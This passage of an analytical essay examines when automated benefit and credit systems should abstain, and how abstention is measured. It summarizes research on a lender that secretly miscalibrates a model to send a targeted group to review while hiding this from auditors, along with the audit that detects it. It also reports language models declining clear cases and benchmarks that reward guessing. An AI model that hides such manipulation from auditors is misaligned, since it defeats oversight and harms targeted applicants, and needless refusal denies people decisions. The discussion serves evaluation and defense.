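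Small groups are the hardest to protect. To promise an error rate of at most 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, an agency needs at least 29 labeled cases from the group, all decided correctly, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. If it wants five such limits to hold at once with the same confidence, it needs 44. An agency with 20 past claims from oyster harvesters can't set a threshold for them with that guarantee.

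### Waiting for a reviewer

Suppose a system refers 100 claims, each of which it had a 70 percent chance of deciding correctly, and adjudicators decide 82 percent of them correctly. Referral produces about 12 more correct decisions, but all 100 claimants have to wait, including the 70 or so who would have received the right decision immediately.

The length of the wait depends on how many claims the system refers. Four adjudicators who each decide 50 claims a week can keep up with 200 referrals a week. If a stricter threshold sends them 250, the backlog grows by 50 a week, and after 12 weeks a new claimant joins a queue of 600, or three weeks' work. According to Afane and colleagues, this kind of bottleneck caused unemployment systems across the United States to fail during the pandemic. The agencies had enough processing capacity, but they couldn't gather and weigh evidence fast enough.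 Experiments on abstention usually don't include the wait in their scores. Jones and colleagues, for example, leave the drawbacks of abstaining to later work.

One way to limit delay is to set a deadline. In Germany, an applicant can sue an authority that has failed to decide within a reasonable time without sufficient reason, normally after three months. In France, an authority's silence for two months generally counts as acceptance, although the exceptions cover most requests for money. Under the French rule, the state bears the consequences of delay instead of the applicant, so it has a reason to keep the queue short. But if an agency meets its deadlines by rushing its reviewers, their decisions may get worse. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, made a similar point in a *Financial Times* article, saying that people who oversee algorithms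 work on tight schedules and have many cases to get through (quoted in Ford School, 2025).

Governments nevertheless rely heavily on human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says it is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on public-sector AI. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are unable to perform it. He wants agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. His conclusion doesn't automatically apply to referrals, because checking an algorithm's recommendation is a different job from deciding a claim without one.

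Two experiments tested people on cases that a system had declined. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), participants judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, which is difficult when the animal is distant or camouflaged. Each participant judged 80 photographs that the AI had declined, 20 in each of four conditions: no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, and both the deferral message and the prediction.

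Participants were significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. This may be partly because the researchers had balanced the photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which made its predictions no better than chance. In general, a prediction on a referred case may still carry some information, but an agency that forwards a doubtful claim marked "probably ineligible" risks passing the system's mistake on to the adjudicator.

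Telling people that a model has abstained can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written descriptions of hospital patients with acute breathing failure and asked them to choose treatments. The cause might be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination, and each cause had its own treatment. An AI gave a separate score for each cause. One group of clinicians saw every score. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong scores, and a few of the right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

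For conditions on which the AI's scores were unreliable, clinicians working without AI made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time, while those who saw the AI's wrong scores did so only 50 percent of the time. Hiding the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained failed to treat significantly more patients who needed treatment, and the effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. All of them had confirmed beforehand that an abstention was not evidence about whether the patient had the condition. For these patients, undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment.

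The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may explain some of the difference. The rest may be because clinicians saw scores for some conditions and a blank for others, and took the blank as a weak "no". An adjudicator could likewise take an open requirement as a weak "no" when a claim's other four requirements are marked as met.

Both experiments are a problem for the rule that refers a case when the reviewer would do better. That rule needs *e*(*x*), the reviewer's chance of being right, which agencies would normally estimate from decisions reviewers made without a machine. A reviewer who knows that a machine has declined the case may decide it differently, so the agency has to measure *e*(*x*) on referred cases, using the message that reviewers will see.

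### Uncertainty as a pretext

An operator may also use referral to make some people give up. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a discrimination investigation, so the lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them to a review with burdensome requirements. Many drop out, and the regulator sees few rejections.

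Rabanser and colleagues show that a lender could build this into the model. The lender trains the model normally on most applicants, but for the targeted group it trains the model to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with a small extra share *ε* for the correct one. With *C* possible answers, the correct one gets *ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*C*. For a loan that the borrower either will or won't repay, an *ε* of 0.2 gives the correct answer a score of 0.6. If the lender refers everyone scored below 0.8, almost the whole group goes to review, even though the model still scores the correct answer higher than the wrong one.

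A test of this manipulation on loan records targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6 percent before the manipulation and 93.7 percent after it, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

The proposed check compares confidence with accuracy. The auditor runs a set of reference cases through the model and sorts them into bands by score. If the scores have not been manipulated, about 60 percent of the answers scored 0.6 should be correct. In the manipulated model, far more of them are correct, and the check flags the model if the gap in any band exceeds a limit set in advance. On the loan records, the gap in the targeted band was 11 percentage points. The lender also has to provide a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that the scores came from its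 actual model without revealing how the model works.

The check fails if the reference cases include too few of the people the lender is targeting. An alarm also doesn't prove bad intent, since models can be badly calibrated by accident. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model but more than five minutes per photograph for a model that estimated age from faces.

A calibration audit also can't detect misuse that happens after the system produces a score. A lender with perfectly calibrated scores could set a very strict threshold and then make the review so tedious that applicants give up. An agency could abuse an applicability gate by telling claimants that they belong to another scheme, and there might be no confidence score to audit.

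A duty to give reasons helps with both. American rules on credit discrimination already impose something close to it. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision, and a rejected applicant is entitled to specific reasons. If the application is incomplete, the lender can send a notice that lists the missing information and sets a deadline for supplying it. "The model was uncertain" is neither a specific reason nor a list of missing information. A lender could still keep asking for documents, but each request would leave a record, and a regulator could count the requests and see who received them. Similarly, if an agency must name the missing fact, the disputed standard or the other responsible body, the claimant can contest what it names.

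### Michigan's fraud accusations

Requiring a system to decide every case can do great harm if the system can't detect when it lacks the facts. In Michigan, one such system wrongly accused over 20,000 people of fraud. Afane and colleagues report that at least one person took her own life after the state assessed $50,000 in penalties against her. Any threshold that referred the doubtful cases to competent investigators would probably have spared many people, even if the investigators had taken months.

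Abstention would have harmed these people much less than it harms someone claiming benefits. An accused worker keeps her wages and her tax refund if the agency postpones a finding of fraud and takes no action in the meantime, but a claimant has no income while the agency postpones a decision. The case against easy referral is therefore strong when a person is asking for something and weak when the state wants to take something away. An agency that uses the same *d* for both will refer too few accusations or too many claims.

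Telling a system to be careful is not enough to get this balance right. When Afane and colleagues told language models to withhold a decision if information was missing, the models also withheld decisions on clear cases.

An agency could reduce the harm of waiting by paying benefits provisionally while a reviewer looks at the claim. But Afane and colleagues point out that agencies take back payments they approved on insufficient evidence, so a claimant who loses on review would owe the state money.

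## How abstention is measured

An agency checking whether its system refers too many claims might start with the abstention rate, the share of incoming claims the system does not rule on. The rate is easy to collect but of little use by itself, because two systems with the same rate can decline completely different claims.

### Two systems that abstain on 15 percent

Of the earlier 1,000 claims, 800 are in scope with complete facts, 120 are in scope but lack a decisive fact, and 80 belong to another scheme. System A and System B each rule on 850 claims and decline to rule on the other 150.

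| True status of the claim | Claims | A rules | A abstains | B rules | B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope, facts complete | 800 | 760 (38 wrongly) | 40 | 650 (13 wrongly) | 150 |
| In scope, decisive fact missing | 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| Outside the rule's scope | 80 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 850 | 150 |

An evaluator who looks only at the complete, in-scope claims will find that A gets 5 percent of its rulings wrong and B gets 2 percent, and will prefer B. But B also ruled on all 200 claims it should have declined. If we count every ruling that was wrong or should not have been made, A has 38 + 60 + 30 = 128, or 15 percent of its rulings, and B has 13 + 120 + 80 = 213, or 25 percent.

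The same table gives the rates of false and missed abstention:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False abstention: complete, in-scope claims declined | 40 of 800 (5%) | 150 of 800 (18.75%) |
| Missed abstention: rulings despite a missing fact | 60 of 120 (50%) | 120 of 120 (100%) |
| Missed abstention: rulings outside the scope | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |

B does worse on all three. It declines claims when its confidence in its answer is low, and it never detects a blank field or a railroad employer. A's 50 percent rate on incomplete claims suggests that its list of required facts needs improvement.

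Someone could still prefer B by arguing that a ruling the system should not have made is a minor fault. Suppose such a ruling carries a penalty of *w*, and a wrong ruling on a complete, in-scope claim carries a penalty of 1. Both systems refer 150 claims, so the penalty for referrals cancels out. A's total penalty is then 38 + 90*w* and B's is 13 + 200*w*, so B's is lower only if *w* is below 25/110, or about 0.23.

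False abstention is harder to measure than the table suggests, because some of the 150 complete claims that B declined may have been close calls that a person ought to decide. Under Chow's rule with a referral cost of 0.2, referring all 150 was worthwhile only if B would have got more than 30 of them wrong. To check this, the agency needs a record of the answers B withheld.

A fuller table would also have a column for each reason the system gives for declining. Suppose A declined 20 of its 50 out-of-scope claims with the message "facts missing". A was right not to rule on them, but the agency would then ask 20 railroad workers for documents about their pay cuts.

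### Whether the right cases were declined

*CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses two figures to summarize where abstentions fall. Abstain alignment is the share of a system's abstentions that fall on cases it should decline. A scores 110 out of 150, or 73 percent, and B scores zero. Three-way accuracy is the share of all cases that the system either rules on correctly or declines when it should. A gets 722 + 60 + 50 = 832 of the 1,000 claims right, and B gets 637.

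Jhawar and colleagues used simulated videos of pairs of vesicles, tiny bubbles of membrane that a thin neck may or may not connect. In some videos, the neck is so faint or intermittent that viewers can't tell whether the vesicles are connected. The researchers trained both their selector and a standard one to recognize these ambiguous videos, then compared the two. When each answered about 80 percent of the time, their error rates on the accepted videos were nearly identical. But the new selector's abstain alignment was 28.3 percentage points higher, a difference that an evaluator who measured only selective risk would have missed.

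Abstain alignment should be paired with a measure of missed abstention, because a system can score well by rarely abstaining. A system that correctly declined one claim from a well-known railroad and ruled on the other 999 would have an alignment of 100 percent, even if it should have declined many of the others.

### The risk-coverage curve

The figures for A and B describe each system at one setting. A system with a confidence score can run at many settings, and researchers often want to compare scores before anyone has chosen a threshold. They rank the cases by confidence, highest first, let the system answer only the top case, then the top two, and so on, and plot the selective risk at each level of coverage. Jaeger and colleagues recommended measuring the area under this risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages these risks, so a lower value is better.

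Suppose a model decides five claims and gets three right. Two confidence scores, P and Q, rank the five answers. P ranks one wrong answer first and the other last. Q ranks the wrong answers second and third.

| Claims decided | Selective risk with P | Selective risk with Q | Errors as a share of all five, P | Errors as a share of all five, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 = 100% | 0/1 = 0% | 20% | 0% |
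| 2 | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1/3 = 33% | 2/3 = 67% | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 2/5 = 40% | 2/5 = 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 49.7% | 41.3% | 24% | 28% |

Q has the better AURC, which is the average of the selective-risk column, but P ranks right answers above wrong ones more often. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six right-wrong pairs, and P ranks the right answer higher in three of them, Q in two.

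AURC reverses the order because it weights errors near the top of the list so heavily. A wrong answer in first place counts as one error out of one, then one out of two, and so on down the list, which adds 45.7 points to the average. A wrong answer in last place adds only 4 points.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC is flawed. They say a system's score should improve if the system gets more accurate, or gets better at ranking its errors last, while the other quality stays the same. AURC does not guarantee this. Three of the four people who had recommended AURC co-wrote the paper.

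Their replacement uses generalized risk, which divides the number of errors a system lets through by the number of all incoming cases, including those it declines. The last two columns of the table show it for P and Q. The area under the generalized risk curve is called AUGRC, and P scores better on it. An error in first place now adds 20 points and an error in last place adds 4, so an error's weight rises in even steps with its rank. AUGRC is also easy to interpret as the share of all cases that end in an undetected error, averaged over the possible thresholds.

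For simple right-or-wrong errors, Traub and colleagues show that

AUGRC = (1 − *R*) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²,

where *a* is the model's accuracy without abstention and *R* is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. For P, *a* is 0.6 and *R* is 0.5, which gives 0.20. For Q, *R* is one-third, which gives 0.24. (The averages in the table are 0.04 higher because five points make a coarse curve. With thousands of cases the gap disappears.) The formula makes it clear that a gain in either accuracy or ranking lowers the area.

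When Traub and colleagues reran the image benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues had built, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which three of the thirteen confidence scores ranked highest on five of the six collections. On one standard set of small photographs, AURC gave a better score to a method that was both less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. The more accurate method had made a few very confident mistakes on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabeled. An agency's old decisions contain wrong labels too, so AURC could penalize a model for disagreeing confidently with an adjudicator's mistake.

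Selective risk is still the right figure for a system already in service, because a claimant who receives a ruling wants to know how likely such rulings are to be wrong, and the claims the system sent elsewhere don't affect that. Neither area corrects for a test that leaves out the claims the system had no authority to decide.

### Comparing systems at the same coverage

The areas require a score that evaluators can vary, and some language models don't have one. Their developers train them to say "I don't know", and evaluators can't then adjust how many questions they decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, explain why a single metric can't compare such models fairly. One model might answer 5 percent of questions and get 99 percent of those right, while another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right.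 As a share of all questions, the cautious model gives wrong answers to 0.05 percent and the other to 8 percent, but the cautious model gives right answers to only 4.95 percent, compared with 72 percent. Neither comparison shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second model might also be right 99 percent of the time if it answered only its surest 5 percent.

Their solution is to compare error rates at matched coverage. The evaluator adjusts one system's threshold until it answers as often as the fixed system, then compares their errors. For P and Q, this means comparing the entries in one row of the table. Q is better when each decides one claim, they tie at two claims, and P is better at three or four.

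Matching also changes how B's 2 percent error rate compares with A's. A ruled on 95 percent of the complete, in-scope claims and B on only 81 percent, so B had left out more of the hard ones. For a fair comparison, A would have to decline its 110 most doubtful rulings in this group. If those included 25 of its 38 errors, A would have 13 errors in 650 rulings, which is also 2 percent.

Zhang and colleagues go on to ask where a lower error rate comes from. A model that has learned to abstain may have got better at choosing which answers to withhold, or may simply know more answers. If *c* is coverage and *r*₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, then

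risk at coverage *c* = *r*₀/*c* − *G*_ans − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_dis.

*G*_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, as a share of the questions answered. *G*_dis is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong. One team adds a threshold that withholds 20 answers, 16 of them wrong. That leaves 14 errors in 80 answers, or 17.5 percent. Another team retrains the model to abstain. The retrained model also declines 20 questions, 16 of which the original would have got wrong, but it correctly answers 4 others that the original got wrong. It makes 10 errors in 80 answers, or 12.5 percent. Its error rate is lower because it answers more questions correctly, not because it is better at abstaining.

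Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a training method that rewards a model for right answers, penalizes it for wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining. They averaged the results over three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that the trained models declined, the original models would have got 84.3 percent wrong. The figure was 59.5 percent for questions declined using a threshold on a simple confidence score, and 84.6 percent using a threshold on a stronger score based on whether several sampled answers agree in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

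Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and added a confidence threshold afterwards. When a small classifier estimated confidence from the model's internal states, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage. This approach did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, so the evidence that a simple threshold can compete with TruthRL is stronger than the evidence that it is superior. The operator can also adjust coverage later by moving the threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage.

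The models were fairly small, and all the questions had answers. Comparing systems at equal coverage also can't correct for a failure to count scope errors. Systems A and B already both rule on 85 percent of claims, and an evaluator who ignores the claims they should have declined will still choose B.

### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Developers adjust language models to do well on tests, so how a test scores abstention can affect how the models behave. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests encourage models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, however unsure the model is. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining.

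Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" might still score lower under its scoring guide than a fair answer that contained an invented fact. They conclude that adding more tests of honesty won't be enough while the main tests reward guessing.

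System A would face the same incentive. If an evaluator counts only correct rulings on complete, in-scope claims, A scores 722 out of 1,000. If A stopped abstaining and ruled correctly on half of the 40 complete claims it had declined, its score would rise to 742, even though it would also rule on 110 more claims that it should have declined.

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost *k* points and an abstention earn 0. A model that is right with probability *p* should answer if

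*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p*/(1 − *p*) > *k*.

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence *t*, the evaluator sets the two sides equal at *p* = *t*, so

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 requires 3 and 0.9 requires 9. Kalai and colleagues print 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. This scoring is Chow's rule applied to an exam, with *d* = 1 − *t*.

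When *d* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 and each error deducts 4 points. On complete, in-scope claims alone, A scores 722 − 4 × 38 = 570 points and B scores 637 − 4 × 13 = 585. If every ruling that a system should not have made also counts as an error, A scores 722 − 4 × 128 = 210 and B scores 637 − 4 × 213 = −215. The penalty discourages guessing, but the evaluator still has to decide which rulings count as errors.

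Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the threshold in each question's instructions, and to do so in established tests, such as those that grade computer code, rather than in specialized ones. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model will do well under some penalties and a bold model under others, and developers can reasonably disagree about which is better. When evaluators state the penalty, one model can adapt to each penalty, and they can check whether it abstains more as the penalty rises. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls this an "open rubric".

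The scheme gives every abstention zero points. This works when a question has an answer the model doesn't know. In the railroad clerk's case, though, declining is the correct response, and A would get no more points for it than for needlessly declining a routine claim. An evaluator could fix this by giving a point for each correct abstention, as three-way accuracy does. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) observes that almost all legal datasets include the correct answer among the options and treat every error alike, so they can't measure how often a model picks a wrong citation when none of the options is right.

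### The same abstention rate with and without the law

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 3,395 multiple-choice questions about South Korean fire-safety law. Each question depends on two linked provisions. For example, a building's floor legally counts as "windowless" if its openings add up to no more than one-thirtieth of the floor area, and a different decree defines how to measure floor area. Every question included the option that it could not be answered from the information given.

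The models answered under three conditions: with no legal text, with both provisions, and with only the first provision. In the last condition the only correct response was to abstain. The researchers had removed questions that a reader could answer from the first provision alone. The table gives results for two of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B:

| Model and text supplied | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
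|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no text | 66.6% | 18.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o, both provisions | 85.2% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o, first provision only | none possible | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, no text | 60.5% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, both provisions | 86.1% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, first provision only | none possible | 45.6% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o abstained on about one question in seven, both when it was given no text and when it was given both provisions. Abstaining without the text was sensible, since the model was working from memory and 22 percent of the answers it gave were wrong. When it had both provisions, every abstention was a failure to use them. Chae and colleagues interpret the two rates the same way and suggest that GPT-4o is too conservative.

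The instructions may explain part of the difference. With no text, the prompt told models to choose the most appropriate option. With one or both provisions, it told them to choose "cannot determine" if the text did not contain the answer, so some of GPT-4o's abstentions with both provisions may come from this instruction. GPT-4o had also written the questions, and newer models may behave differently.

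The comparison between models doesn't depend on that change of prompt, because they all received the same instructions in each condition. With both provisions, Qwen3-32B was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o and abstained much less, so a test that always supplied both would have put it ahead. With one provision missing, Qwen3-32B gave an unsupported answer to 46 percent of the questions, compared with 28 percent for GPT-4o.

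Such a test would also have missed a side effect of specialist training. Chae and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models further on legal text. Both models became more accurate when given either no text or both provisions, but they abstained less often when a provision was missing. Asking the same question with and without the necessary text exposes this problem, and researchers have built similar paired tasks for AI agents.

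### Auditing a system in service

Unlike the fire-safety and vesicle researchers, an agency has no answer key for its incoming claims. To estimate false abstention, it has to draw a random sample of the claims its system declined to decide and have people judge whether the system should have decided them.

Suppose System A handles 100,000 claims in a year and declines 15,000. The agency draws 200 of these at random, and its adjudicators find that 54 were in scope with complete facts. The estimated share of abstentions that were false is 54/200 = 0.27. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another, is

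√(0.27 × 0.73 / 200) ≈ 0.031.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 0.06, on either side of 0.27, from 0.21 to 0.33. The agency can estimate that A wrongly declined between about 3,100 and 5,000 claims. The sample would take four adjudicators about a week if each can decide 50 claims a week. To halve the width of the interval, the agency would need 800 files, or about a month of the team's time.

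This interval describes the share of *abstentions* that were false. The false abstention rate in the table for A and B is the share of *complete, in-scope claims* that the system declined, so the agency also needs to know how many such claims A ruled on. Suppose a second sample, drawn from the 85,000 rulings, shows that about 89 percent, or roughly 76,000, were on complete, in-scope claims. Adding the roughly 4,000 such claims that A wrongly declined gives a total of about 80,000, so the false abstention rate is about 5 percent.

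The sample of rulings also reveals missed abstentions, but the formula above works badly when they are rare. If none of 200 rulings was outside the scope, the formula would give an interval from zero to zero, although the true rate could be as high as 1.5 percent.

The labels have to be reliable too, and small mistakes matter most when what is being counted is rare. Suppose 35 of 1,000 sampled rulings are outside the rule's scope. If the labelers catch all 35 but also mislabel 2 percent of the other 965, they will report about 54, or 5.4 percent instead of 3.5 percent. Having two people label each file independently would reveal some of these mistakes. Labelers should also not know what the system did with a claim, since the experiments with wildlife photographs and hospital cases showed that a message about abstention can change people's decisions.

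Even accurate rates can mislead when the mix of claims changes. Suppose a new online form leaves out the question of whether the worker objected to a pay cut. Of the next 1,000 claims, 600 are complete and in scope, 320 lack a decisive fact and 80 are out of scope. System A has not changed, so it still declines to rule on 5 percent of the complete claims, half of the incomplete ones and 62.5 percent of those outside its scope. Its abstention rate rises from 15 to 24 percent, and the share of its rulings that are wrong or that it should not have made rises from 15 to 29 percent.

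An agency that looked only at these totals might blame the model and retrain it. If the agency has measured the rates separately for each reason, it can apply those rates to the old mix of claims and get the old totals back, which points to the new form as the cause. This works only if the claims within each group are as hard as before. If the complete claims now include more close disputes about pay, A's error rate on them may also rise.

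## Whether being out of scope can be told apart from being uncertain

Once an agency knows that a claimant works for a railroad, a single threshold and an applicability gate lead to the same referral. They differ when the file doesn't record the employer's status and the system must rely on the claim's other facts. Supporters of a single threshold want to use those facts to estimate the chance that the claim is out of scope, much as a model estimates the chance that its answer is right. Machine-learning researchers have worked for decades on a similar problem, detecting inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Their results indicate how far a statistical detector could replace a gate.

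### Distance, density and confidence

Chow's rule rejects cases that lie close to the boundary between two answers. In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson added a rule, called distance rejection, for cases that lie far from every known class. They estimated the density of training data around a case and rejected the case if the density was below a threshold.

Some measure distance. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its internal features, before it picks an answer. A common detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from the case to the nearest class:

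*D*² = min over classes *c* of (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c),

where *z* is the case's features, *μ*_c is the average for class *c* in the training data, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose there are only two features, weekly pay and length of service, which are unrelated and have standard deviations of $200 and 4 years. A claim that is $400 and 4 years above the nearest class's averages has *D*² = 2² + 1² = 5.

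Other detectors estimate the density of the training data and decline inputs that are improbable under it. A third group uses the classifier's confidence, usually its highest class probability. Chow's rule uses the same quantity, but these detectors treat a low value as a sign that the case comes from outside the training distribution.

Researchers commonly report two figures for a detector. The AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar case as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The other is the share of unfamiliar cases the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

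### Dogs that look like trucks

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these signals measures whether a case comes from a different source. Confidence measures how sure the model is about which known label fits, and distance measures how unusual the model's internal features are for the case. Either can be high or low for a case from any source.

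Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It classified many dogs as trucks, with confidence scores distributed almost exactly like those for real trucks, so a confidence threshold couldn't separate the two groups. Using confidence can also cause in-scope inputs to be mistaken for out-of-scope ones. Many ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label because they contain several objects, and classifiers are unsure about them even though they come from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues used confidence to separate these photographs from pictures of new kinds of object, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

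Across 14 image models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar ones. The largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, still accepted 45 to 56 percent of them. Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It accepted at least 95 percent of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. For pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the paper's table lists 83 to 88 percent, but its main text gives over 92 percent.

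The model may have been right to accept many of the caption pairs, because they call for the same three answers as the training data. Guérin and colleagues made the same objection to detectors of unfamiliar inputs in general, since a model can be right about an unfamiliar case. But the detector did fail as a way to find cases from a different source.

Distance from the training data can also fail to show that a case is out of scope. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95 percent accuracy, and then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training images. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because training had not rewarded features that separate the two. A model trained to sort payable from unpayable claims can fail in the same way with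 railroad clerks. If they quit for the same reasons as other clerks, the model can perform its trained task perfectly without any feature that distinguishes their employers.

To find out how much of the error came from this overlap, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of familiar and unfamiliar images, labeled by source. Real detectors don't have these labels. Even with them, the classifier couldn't cleanly separate the two groups on the harder sets, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because a classifier not limited to a flat boundary might do better, but the result is a reasonable estimate of how well the features distinguish the two groups.

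Even when the features contain the distinction, a detector based on distance can miss it. Suppose a detector uses 50 unrelated features, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and only one of them relates to railroads. An ordinary claim has a squared distance of about 50, give or take 10. A railroad claim that is 3 standard deviations out on the one useful feature has a squared distance of about 58, well within the ordinary range. On that feature alone, only about 0.3 percent of ordinary claims would lie as far out.

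Li and colleagues measured this effect by restricting the distance detector to the combinations of features that best separated a given set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Its AUROC rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those combinations required examples of the images the detector was meant to detect, and the combinations that worked for one set made the detector worse on others. If an agency tuned its detector to identify railroad workers, the detector might therefore become worse at identifying people who had worked in another state.

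### Repairs that did not work

An obvious fix is to combine distance with confidence. Li and colleagues added the two scores and also tested a published method for merging them. The combinations helped some models detect pictures of textures but gave no consistent improvement on the other sets. A network computes its confidence from its internal features, so an unfamiliar case with the same features as a familiar one also gets the same confidence.

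Another approach is to train the classifier to give low confidence to a collection of outside examples. This improved detection of most kinds of new object, but it also lowered confidence on familiar objects that looked a little different. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percent on images whose conditions had changed but whose labels had not. An agency that trained its system this way to refer people the state's rule doesn't cover might also refer people in new occupations whom the rule does cover.

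Designers can also add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class works when the out-of-scope examples in training resemble those that appear later.

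Jaeger and colleagues had already found that measuring only the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what a model has learned gave no advantage on new kinds of image. Li and colleagues offer an explanation. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate and would disappear with unlimited data from the familiar source, even though unfamiliar cases would still exist. In their experiment with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar cases got worse as they added training data.

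Performance improved slowly with model size. On the hardest set, even the largest model tested had an irreducible error of over 5 percent, meaning the classifier trained with the correct sources still had an AUROC below 0.95.

Density estimates model the source of the data directly, but a low density doesn't mean that another source is more likely. Suppose a single measurement follows a bell curve centered on 0 for familiar cases and on 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses only the familiar density has to treat a case at 2 and a case at −2 alike, because both have the same density under the familiar curve. But the case at 2 is about 7 times as likely under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, while the case at −2 is only about 1/400 as likely.

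Density also depends on how finely the model divides the cases. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed may rate any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat, though someone looking for other animals would consider neither unusual. They conclude that the user has to define out-of-distribution by deciding which differences count.

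### A selector that uses two quantities

The bell-curve example suggests that a selector needs to compare two densities. Let *g*(*x*) be the density of cases like *x* among unfamiliar cases, divided by their density among familiar ones. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, work out the best selector for a system that will receive both difficult familiar cases and unfamiliar ones. It uses the classifier's highest class probability *p*(*x*), calculated as if the case were familiar, together with the ratio of the two densities. The system should decline when

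(1 − *c*_in − *c*_out) × (1 − *p*(*x*)) + *c*_out × *g*(*x*) > *c*_in,

where *c*_in is the cost of declining a familiar case, *c*_out is the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one, and the rest of the weight falls on wrong answers to familiar cases. If *c*_out is zero, this reduces to Chow's rule. If *c*_in and *c*_out add up to 1, wrong answers carry no weight and only the density ratio matters.

The single-threshold view leads to the same kind of rule. Its expected cost of ruling was *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*), where *s* is the chance that the claim is out of scope, and the system refers the claim when this exceeds *d*. Dividing by 1 − *s* and rearranging gives

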